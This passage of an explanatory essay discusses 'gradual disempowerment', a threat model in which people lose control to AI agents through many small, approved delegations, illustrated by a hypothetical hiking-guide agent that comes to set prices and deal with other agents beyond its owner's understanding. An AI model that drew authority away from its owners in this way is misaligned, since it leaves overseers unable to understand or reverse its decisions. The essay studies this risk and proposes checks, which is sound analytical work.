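People could also lose control without any agent escaping or breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose some of their influence, even if each change looks sensible.

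The hiking guide could go this way. At first, its owner approves each update. The updates are good, so the owner lets the agent publish them without approval, then choose suppliers, then set prices. Two years later, the agent deals mainly with the suppliers' agents, and the owner no longer knows why the maps cost what they do. The owner agreed to every step and could, in theory, reverse any of them.

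Requiring permission offers little protection here, because people grant it. Experienced Claude Code users already let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users do. Most of them probably have good reasons, which makes this route hard to block, because an approval step is unlikely to stop actions that each look right.

A defender of direct access can reply that most people already delegate to systems they can't explain, such as their bank and electricity supply, and are better off for not having to understand them. Owners also notice when profits fall, and can change suppliers or dismiss an agent that serves them badly. If agents do a job better and people can take it back, handing it over isn't a worrying loss of control.

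People may not be able to take back control from agents. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5,000 a month, and replacing its agents with staff would cost an extra $9,000 a month. It can't afford to replace them unless its competitors do the same. Electricity companies employ engineers who understand the grid, but a company that gives all its decisions to agents may have nobody left who knows the work.

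There is little evidence on this route. Uuk and colleagues left it out of their review, which covered AI systems that actively resist control, so their rating of "weakly plausible" doesn't apply to it. Researchers can't learn much about it from testing single models either, because it depends on how thousands of companies respond to one another.

Requiring a human owner does help in one way. As long as agents can't own property, their earnings belong to somebody who can spend them, pay taxes on them and vote. If agents kept their own money, institutions would lose one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for them to serve people. But ownership keeps an owner in charge only if the owner could still run things differently. A company could test this by having its staff work without the agents for a day, much as hospitals practise for a computer failure.
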